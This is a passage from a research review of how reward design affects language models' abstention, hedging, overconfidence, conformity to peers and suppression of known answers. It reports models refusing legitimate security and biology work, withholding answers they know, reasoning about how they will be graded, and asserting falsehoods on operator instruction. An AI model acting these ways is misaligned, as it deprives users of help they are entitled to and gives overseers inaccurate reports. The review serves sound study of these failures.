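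Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests of Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with different safeguards. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, the report published with the model's release, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The hypothesis requires a mismatch between what a model believes and what it reports, but in the opposite direction, with the model sounding less sure than it is. Training with an evaluator that prefers plain answers to hedged ones, as most of the reward models in the earlier tests did, could produce this overconfidence, but Anthropic's finding does not establish that cause.

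OpenAI's models became more cautious over the same period. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If Sol answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, it would have answered 46 of the other 50 wrongly and given no definite answer to 4. Astra would then have answered 54 correctly and about 23 wrongly, and given no definite answer to about 23.

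A model that had only learned to say "I don't know" more often would have lost some right answers as well as wrong ones. Astra's accuracy rose, so either it abstained mostly on questions that Sol got wrong, or it learned enough new facts to make up for the right answers it withheld. The first explanation is honest doubt, but under the second, some of the abstentions could still be excessive.

OpenAI has its own hallucination test, but outsiders can make little use of it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card gives "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions.

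A year earlier the companies were in almost the reverse order. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's high positions to accuracy. By September 2026 Anthropic had the most accurate model, and that model gave a wrong answer on 73% of the questions it did not get right. How readily a model answers is therefore not a lasting trait of its developer, and a few months of further training can change it a good deal.

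The same developer can also release a much more reticent model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from a factual test in several languages. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and said it was unsure on 55.2%, so it was right on at most a third. When it gave an answer, it was right at most 73% of the time. A model withholding answers it knew would probably have been right more often when it did answer, so this model's caution looks largely justified.

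### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that someone knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 20 models on questions where they should abstain. Its 20 datasets include questions that nobody can answer, that leave out essential information, or that rest on a false premise. A model that abstains on these questions cannot be hiding an answer it knows, so the benchmark measures only whether models abstain too little.

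Larger models were hardly better than small ones at abstaining. Additional training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training covers most. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often but did not solve the problem.

Right-or-wrong grading would explain the fall in abstention after reasoning training, since abstaining then earns no more than an error. A model that has practised on thousands of solvable problems may also have learned to treat every question as solvable. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the large drop in hallucination between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests that the best current models may do better.

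### How raters made an assistant evasive in 2022

Models also decline to answer some questions because the subject is sensitive, even when they could answer correctly. The clearest case of evaluators training a model to be evasive involves such questions.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes an assistant trained on two kinds of human judgement. In some conversations, raters asked for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke the assistant into saying something harmful and marked the more harmful reply.

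The resulting assistant often met sensitive questions with a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported in a second paper that year, *Constitutional AI*, that the assistant could also remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attributed the evasiveness to the raters, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

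The incentive resembles the one for vague answers. A reply that engages with a dangerous subject might say something harmful and be heavily penalized, while "I can't answer that" gives a rater nothing to object to. If evaluators rate that refusal highly for harmlessness, the assistant scores well by using it whenever a question looks risky. The episode is strong evidence that evaluators can train a model into evasion. But because the raters were punishing harm rather than factual error, it is only indirect evidence about what happens when evaluators punish confident mistakes.

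Constitutional AI was meant to produce an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. The method has two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
2. A model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices replace the human judgements of harmlessness in training the reward model. Judgements of helpfulness still come from people.

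The resulting assistant was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections to a request instead of ending the discussion. When the researchers trained it for too long, though, it became harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its replies to such requests. These reassurances had partly replaced evasion as a formula that scored well.

The researchers also changed the instructions for people comparing the finished assistants, asking them to prefer thoughtful harmless replies to evasive ones. Evasive models looked worse under the new instructions, which makes the harmlessness scores in the two papers harder to compare. The change also suggests that having raters mark evasion down is a simple way to stop it being a safe choice for models.

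### Needless refusals today

Some current refusals are deliberate policy. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that can pass requests flagged as risky to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure and another that included the older model's answers.

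These safeguards also affect the factual tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the older model took over on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The published rates for Fable models therefore combine results from more than one model. Much of Fable 5's caution about biology came from a rule that Anthropic deliberately imposed, but a reader who saw only a table of refusals might attribute it to training.

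Most of the evidence on unintended refusals comes from the developers themselves. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic found that, on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

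The Sonnet result is consistent with a higher threshold for helping. If a model can't distinguish criminals from security engineers, training it to refuse more criminals will also make it refuse more engineers. Astra improved on both sides, which suggests that it became better at distinguishing them. Sonnet 5 also hallucinates markedly less than its predecessor, so a release can become more reliable about facts while becoming more restrictive about a sensitive subject.

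### Published rules against evasive answers

Developers now tell their models in public documents not to use balance or vagueness to avoid answering. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to give each view of a disputed subject the weight the evidence supports, and not to inflate weak claims for balance. OpenAI also asks the assistant to be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction, so it may refuse openly but shouldn't quietly avoid the task.

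OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, not a casual tone or a hint about the user's opinions. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good reply supplies the plan, while dwelling on whether such a company can be ethically justified breaks the rules because the user didn't ask about that. The October 2026 version also lists honesty among its central values.

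Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put things kindly, but it should generally avoid being deliberately vague, and it can decline to answer without being vague. By default, Claude keeps its opinions on divisive political questions to itself. This reticence is meant for questions on which reasonable people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. Anthropic also treats unhelpful answers as having a downside, so Claude can't assume that saying nothing is safe.

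Both companies thus permit abstention but object to concealment. By that distinction, a model may say "I don't know", but it should not answer "a city in the south-east of the country" when it knows which city. A cautious model can still misjudge which questions are open. If Claude wrongly treats a settled scientific question as a matter of values, it will present two sides in good faith, and a reader will see false balance.

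Establishing how far models follow such rules is harder. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
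| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Honesty and transparency were among the areas that improved. But with fewer than three conversations for each point, the test cannot measure compliance with a single rule, such as the one against false balance. The conversations were also simple and everyday, and a model is more likely to be evasive when a user presses it on a difficult subject. The model used as the grader ranked first when it graded its own replies, which may reflect real quality or a preference for its own style. Guo and Wolfe checked the scoring guides against human-labelled replies, and they advise against taking the absolute percentages too seriously.

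Broad scores can also miss particular faults. Anthropic's assessment found that Opus 5 followed Claude's constitution particularly well, but also that it gave overconfident answers. Mythos 5.1 more often followed an operator's instruction to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. A model that does this might just as readily give vague answers if an operator asked for them.

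### When a role rewards ambiguity

*Crisis-Bench* (2026) tested whether models can use ambiguity well when it is rewarded. Each model played a company's public-relations agent during a simulated seven-day crisis. The agent knew facts that the public did not, and a simulated share price responded to how the public received the agent's statements. Some models withheld information skilfully enough to steady the price, while others let ethical concerns override the role.

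Like the Confidence Game, this simulation is evidence about ability. Some models can evidently choose words that reveal less than they know, so a lack of skill would not prevent strategic vagueness. But the simulation's task called for discretion, and a user asking for the capital of Australia does not. The experiment leaves open whether training ever makes models withhold what they know when the task doesn't call for it.

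### What could lie behind the same abstention rate

Three models that each left 40 of 100 factual questions unanswered on AA-Omniscience would receive the same marks for those questions, even if they abstained for different reasons. One might lack the answers. Another might be able to answer many of the questions but have learned that its evaluator penalizes errors heavily. The third might abstain because its developer told it to avoid certain subjects.

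Asking a model for its best guess separates honest abstention, where it doesn't know the answer, from withholding. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it got few of the extra questions right, so most of its abstentions on SimpleQA were honest. If Gemini 4 Argon guessed correctly on 10% of the questions it now leaves unanswered, its abstentions would be mostly honest as well. If it were right on 70%, it would be withholding answers that most users would want, although an engineer who needed 90% certainty would still prefer that it abstain. A model following a rule about sensitive subjects might refuse to guess, or might answer when the same fact came up in an innocent context.

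Even if a model clearly withheld something it knew, that would not show that the reward was the cause. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the document or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and a model may apply what it learned in training to situations where it doesn't fit. The document also omits much of how OpenAI trains its models. Testing whether the reward is responsible requires retraining the model under a different one, which only its developer can do unless the model is open.

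A model's written reasoning can also provide evidence of strategic abstention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks what the company calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. If a model wrote that a wrong answer would be marked down, and then replied "I don't know" to a question it could answer, that would be unusually direct evidence that it was abstaining strategically. The absence of such reasoning would be much weaker evidence that it was not, because a model can abstain out of a habit reinforced by training without reasoning about grades.

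## Whether models move toward consensus answers

A model can avoid a penalty for being wrong by abstaining or by repeating the answer everyone expects. Researchers use the word "herding" for three behaviours that can look like the second strategy. In convergence, different models give similar answers to the same question. In copying, a model adopts an opinion that someone has shown it. In suppression, a model has information that points to one answer but gives another because its evaluator expects that answer and scores it higher. For example, it might say that Australia's capital is Sydney when its information points to Canberra.

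Only suppression matches the economic theory, in which a forecaster hides her evidence to protect her reputation. Convergence and copying can occur even in a model that is not rewarded for agreeing.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers were to 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was almost as high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82.

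A similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to one request share a topic and tone even when their ideas differ. In the original study's data, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

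It is unclear whether people's answers would vary more. About 90% of the answers to the time request in Schaeffer and colleagues' copy of the data compared time to a river, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers, then left them out because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### Raters' preference for typical text

Human preference data may cause part of the convergence. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters favour typical text, using a dataset with separate rater scores for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, matching each pair on prompt and correctness score. They measured typicality as the average log probability that a pretrained model gave to each piece of the text.

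In pairs of answers matched on correctness, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Each standard deviation of difference in typicality multiplied the odds of this by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on which of two pretrained models measured typicality. An answer's chance of scoring higher rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference went from one standard deviation below the mean to one above. Because the pairs were matched only on correctness, raters may have been rewarding clearer writing as well as familiarity.

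*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what such a preference does in training. Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. Let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. Among equally good answers, the best policy then raises each answer's original probability to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model compares time to a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 10%, and γ is 3, the trained model chooses the river 89% of the time, the thief 11% and the weaver less than 1%. A modest preference can therefore nearly eliminate the rarer answers.

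Trained models can still produce varied answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for one answer.

This mechanism doesn't require suppression. "Typical" here means likely under the starting model, so on a factual question the preference makes a model give its most likely answer more often. A model that initially answered "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time would answer "Canberra" 77% of the time with γ at 3. It would move towards "Sydney" only if that had already been its most likely answer, or if raters rewarded "Sydney" for some other reason.

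Convergence also has causes that don't involve raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how researchers traced a stock story pattern, featuring the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. Models trained on the same material could share such patterns whatever their evaluators preferred. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead attributes convergence to the drift penalty, arguing that it makes models overweight majority opinions. Convergence is also not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers vary too much. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of their result open.

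### Following the crowd's choices

Copying is easier to test, because researchers can change what a model sees. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a 2006 experiment called Music Lab, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. They gave 13 models the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each model simulated thousands of agents with different backgrounds and musical tastes. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which ones to recommend.

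For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. The rest worked in 16 separate groups of 720, in which each agent could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. In half of these groups the songs appeared in random order, and in the other half the most recommended came first. The researchers compared each song's share of recommendations with the counts visible (p) and hidden (q), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

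D = Σ p log(p/q)

D is zero when the counts have no effect. On average, the models' D was about nine times the human figure when songs were in random order and four times when popular songs came first. Models designed to reason before answering moved much less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when popular songs came first.

Human groups also recovered better from a misleading start than the models, which showed no consistent correction. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab groups, popularity matched people's independent preferences more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

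The human comparison is only a rough guide, because people in Music Lab listened to real songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics. On factual questions the comparison can reverse, with models conforming less than people. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models adopted a unanimous majority's wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when told to reason step by step, compared with a human benchmark of 32%.

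Hashemi and colleagues offered no reward for agreement or accuracy, so their result cannot show that models agree in order to score well. The agents may have treated the counts as evidence of quality, and the counts did partly reflect quality.

### Following analysts' ratings

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, tested whether models copy analysts' ratings, using 8,868 financial reports. Each report opened with a rating of the company's shares as bullish, neutral or bearish, followed by several pages of analysis. They asked models for their own rating after showing them the original report, the report without its opening sentence, or the report with a false rating in that sentence.

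GPT-5 agreed with the analyst on 87.4% of reports when the rating was missing and 94.6% when it was visible. When the rating was false, GPT-5 matched it on 34% of reports. Coincidence can explain matches on at most about 13% of reports, because that is how often GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst when it saw no rating. The false rating therefore changed its answer on at least roughly a fifth of reports. Other models matched the false ratings 11% to 60% of the time.

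Copying the analysts brought little benefit. Hu and Zhao derived the correct ratings from later share returns. By that measure, the analysts were right about 33% of the time, while someone who rated every share neutral would have been right 40% of the time. GPT-5 scored about the same whether or not it saw the analysts' ratings.

The analysts rated 72% of the shares bullish, although only 30% deserved that rating. Hong and Kubik's study of promotions found that brokerages have rewarded optimism, and a model that copies analysts can reproduce their optimism without being rewarded for it. Researchers who examine only the model's outputs could mistake this inherited optimism for a response to the model's own reward.

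### When following others is sensible

A model that changes its answer after seeing others disagree may be using good evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model's own answer has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. Four peers, each right 60% of the time, all give the other answer. If they reached it independently, their combined evidence favors it by (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. The peers' answer then has a 56% chance of being right, so the model should switch.

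If the peers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, four of them provide no more evidence than one. Their agreement then favours their answer by odds of only 1.5 to 1, and the model's own answer still has a 73% chance of being right. Copying is therefore riskier when models converge, because models that share training data may agree without having checked one another.

Models give up right answers more often when more peers give a wrong one. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), one peer giving a wrong answer reversed 11.2% of models' right answers on a multiple-choice exam, and four reversed 22.8%. The models nearly always switched to the peers' answer and seldom abstained. *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports that models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, as would be expected if they relied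 on others where their own knowledge was weak.

### Signs of a suppressed answer

To find suppression, researchers need evidence of what a model would have said without pressure to agree. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for this evidence in the internal activity of four open models. Their questions required an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify the country as Spain. After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

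The researchers used a method that estimates which words a model is close to producing, even if it never writes them. They measured how often "Spain" was among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated country. The last two columns of the table cover only cases where the model gave in.

| Model | Gave in to three peers | Original step detected, earlier answer visible | Original step detected, earlier answer hidden |
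|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 points above control | 43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 | 29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 | 25 |

A model could therefore say "Rome" while still representing Spain. It did so even when its earlier answer was hidden, so it was not just rereading "Madrid". In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the signal for the original step also sometimes restored the original answer.

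This is the closest evidence for suppression, but Ni and Zou call what they detected a premise, not a belief. Three of the models also represented the country behind the peers' answer, so they may have represented both possibilities at once. An earlier attempt to read the preferred answer directly failed a basic check. When the researchers told a model to report an answer other than its own, their method did not rank the model's own answer first in any of 1,000 cases.

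Models' private answers can differ from their public ones. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question and told three of them to keep asserting a false answer. After each round, the researchers asked the other seven for an answer that nobody else would see. These agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. The discussion had usually changed their private answers as well, and many agreed with the false claim without saying so publicly.

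Agents that still gave the right answer in private almost never endorsed the false one, but they openly rejected it in only 61.9% of turns. In most of the other turns, they hedged or ignored it. These agents were non-committal even though they could give the right answer. A wish to avoid standing out could explain this, but so could politeness or a change of subject.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Agents with private objections to a policy conformed in public between 64% and 94% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was still between 52% and 92% after YS removed both the instruction to fit in and the claim that most people supported the policy. But the prompt assigned the private objections, so the agents were partly playing a role. The study also counted neutral statements as conforming, so these rates combine vague answers with real agreement.

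None of these three experiments changed what an evaluator rewarded, so they cannot connect a hidden answer to a score.

### Forecasts near the crowd or near 50%

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, says that language models hedge towards 50% and that this bias "likely" comes from RLHF. The system's developers correct for the bias by making the final forecasts more extreme. For example, doubling the logarithm of the odds turns a forecast of 70% into 84%.

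The report includes no experiment showing that RLHF is the cause. The system also combines several forecasts, and an average of honest forecasts based on different evidence tends to be too close to 50%. A correction that improves the combined forecast therefore does not prove that any individual forecast was strategically cautious.

Staying near the consensus is also different from staying near 50%. If a prediction market puts an event at 97%, a forecaster protecting her reputation would move towards 97%, while one who dislikes extreme claims would move towards 50%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found some of both tendencies in models that could see market prices, with forecasts that generally stayed close to the market but were usually less extreme. Llama 4 Scout avoided extreme probabilities even when the market price implied near certainty.

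Market prices combine many people's information, so staying close to them is often good forecasting. The comparison also covered only outcomes that came true, where a lower probability always looks worse. To detect suppression, researchers would need the same model's forecast from before it saw the price, and a way to work out how far the price should have changed that forecast.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared a forecasting model's stated confidence with estimates drawn from its internal activity. The internal estimates were much better calibrated, so the model's internal activity contained information about its reliability that its stated confidence did not reflect. But the model was overconfident, and the researchers did not test whether it moved towards consensus answers.

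### A direct test

A direct test would change the reward and then check whether the model still had its original information. Researchers could choose questions that a model usually gets right but that have a common wrong answer, such as the capital of Australia, and record the model's confidence in each answer. They would then train copies of the model under different penalties, without presenting the common answer as other people's opinion.

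Suppose the evaluator penalizes common mistakes less, as in the earlier example, so that a wrong common answer loses only half a point on the usual scale. The table shows whether a model should give its own answer or the common one, depending on how much its own answer loses if wrong.

| Loss if its own answer is wrong | Give the common answer | Abstain | Give its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 50% sure of its own | Never | Above 50% |
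| 1 | Below 57% | Never | Above 57% |
| 3 | Below 67% | 67% to 75% | Above 75% |

As in that example, a heavier penalty on the model's own answer can lead it to give the answer to which it assigns a lower probability. Under the largest penalty, it also abstains when it assigns its own answer a fairly high probability. The experiment could therefore distinguish herding from abstention and measure how the penalty affects each.

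The researchers would test each copy on new questions to see whether the habit spread beyond the training examples. They would also ask indirect questions, such as which city Australia's parliament meets in. If a copy answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital but "Canberra" when asked about parliament, it would have kept at least some of the relevant knowledge. If it answered "Sydney" both times, training might have changed that knowledge. The researchers could check by rewarding only correct answers and measuring how quickly the copy returned to "Canberra".

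## Reward designs that discourage non-committal answers

A fixed penalty for wrong answers sets one confidence threshold for every user. If the model states its confidence as a number instead, each user can choose their own threshold. But training must then reward the model most for stating its actual confidence.

### Why the Brier score favours the true probability

Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. Under the Brier score, its penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is therefore

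p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is zero when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p that the answer is right, and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest penalty. The other term, p(1 − p), does not depend on what the model states. It is zero when the answer is certain to be either right or wrong.

A model that answers every question with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0% therefore gets a perfect score. A model that has a 70% chance of being right and states 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21. Scoring confidence alone thus gives a model a reason to answer "Unknown" whenever it isn't sure.

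*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) closed this loophole by fixing the answer before scoring the confidence. A Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters first answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Training changed only the rating. The reward was the log score, also a proper scoring rule.

On TriviaQA, this cut the calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On subjects not covered in training, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 for medical exam questions but stayed close to 0.29 for common-sense questions.

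The researchers also tried two fixes by Leng and colleagues, which reward confidence in answers that a reward model scores highly. These left the TriviaQA error at 0.33 and 0.36, so this approach apparently improves factual calibration less than checking the answers does.

### Paying for right answers as well

Fixing the answer prevents a model from giving up, but the training then can't improve the answer either. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained both together with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is

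c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest model expects p − p(1 − p), which equals p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right is then worth 0.49 on average, a guess with a 30% chance 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence nothing. The model does best by giving its most probable answer together with its true confidence. It has no reason to say "I don't know", because a low number expresses the same doubt and leaves the user with a guess.

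This reward is closely related to the fixed error penalty. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that rewards of this type are equivalent to asking the same question under every confidence threshold at once. A model that states 70% confidence is treated as answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every threshold above it. RLCR gives a threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count more than high ones. One model can therefore serve both the quiz player and the engineer described earlier.

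Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and answering it required facts from two of them. The researchers removed one or both of these two paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The last two columns of the table average results over six other sets of questions.

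| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Other sets: right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA by about 90% compared with the right-or-wrong reward, and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. For models trained on mathematics, the error fell less, from 0.26 to 0.10. On the unfamiliar sets the error more than halved, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points. The remaining error was mostly overconfidence. When the model gave several conflicting answers to one unfamiliar question, its confidence in them tended to add up to more than 100%.

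RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its doubts before it states a number. The reward mattered far more than this analysis. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

An overly strict checker can teach a model to abstain too often, and it could also teach an RLCR model to overstate its doubt. On HotpotQA, the checker accepted only an exact match with the answer key. If a checker rejects 40% of right answers because of their wording, a model that is certain that the answer is Canberra scores best by stating 60% confidence. Damani and colleagues' proof also assumes that the stated confidence has no other use. If stating high confidence gained the model permission to act, the model would have a reason to overstate it. Lovén and Tarkoma's reserve addresses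 this problem.

### When giving up pays

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because too much weight on the Brier score can favor non-answers. If a developer doubles that weight to improve calibration, a model that honestly reports its confidence p has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. Answering "Unknown" at 0% confidence scores 0, so a model that is 40% sure of an answer gets a higher expected reward by withholding it.

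Tan and colleagues derive a condition that rules this out for any proper scoring rule. At a stated confidence of zero, a right answer must score at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because it gives both answers 0. The version with the doubled weight fails it because the right answer scores −1 and the wrong one 0.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model under different rewards. The table shows the share of correct answers on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed, and on easy problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

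| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier weight doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

By the end of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 under rewards that allowed it. With the doubled weight, it correctly answered about a sixth fewer easy HotpotQA questions and less than half as many hard ones, as would be expected if it gave up on the questions it was least sure about.

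On DeepMath, the model trained on a reward meant to produce honest doubt lost almost all its accuracy. The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward solved 53% of the easy problems, so it must have had a better than even chance on some of them. Giving up on those was a mistake even under the doubled weight. The reward meant to produce honest doubt did no visible harm on BigMath, another mathematics set. Such a reward can therefore train a model to withhold answers, but the size of the effect is hard to predict.

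An asymmetric penalty does not have to encourage non-committal answers. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If the model is 70% sure, its expected reward is highest when it states 70%. Stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, so overstating confidence is penalized nearly three times as heavily as understating it by the same amount.

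In the experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily tended to make models less overconfident. The reward in this example produced good calibration on BigMath, but accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was only 33%. A reward that is sound in theory may therefore still give poor results in training.

### An algorithm that distorts confidence

Even a well-designed reward can fail if the training algorithm alters it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, compares several replies to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

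To see what the division does, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two replies forecast 60% and 80%. Both forecasts are 10 points off, so their expected Brier scores are equal.

| | Penalty for 60% | Penalty for 80% | After GRPO: 60% | After GRPO: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −1 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | 0.36 | 0.64 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

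The bolder forecast wins more often but loses by more. The division makes every win and loss the same size, so only the frequency of winning matters, and training pushes the model's forecasts towards 80% and higher.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated this with a log-score reward in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained a small Qwen model to predict, for real biological experiments, whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy was about the same. In a simulation with a much simpler model, GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. They found a similar bias when they analyzed the Brier score, but they did not train a model with that score.

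The distortion in these experiments discourages hedging. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, shows that the division can also flatten forecasts or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on how widely the rewards vary under each outcome. A model could therefore learn to hedge too much because of its training algorithm rather than its evaluator. Leaving out the division, as both *AlphaBet* and Tan and colleagues did, fixes this.

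### Stating the stakes in the question

A developer can also tell the model how the evaluator will score it, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. They tested four leading models of the time, without any new training, by adding an instruction to each SimpleQA question. The instruction gave the credit for abstaining, which was 50%, 75% or 90% for error penalties of 1, 3 and 9. For a penalty of 0, it asked for a best guess.

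| Model | Right, no rubric | Right, told to guess | Score at L = 1, no rubric | Score at L = 1, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
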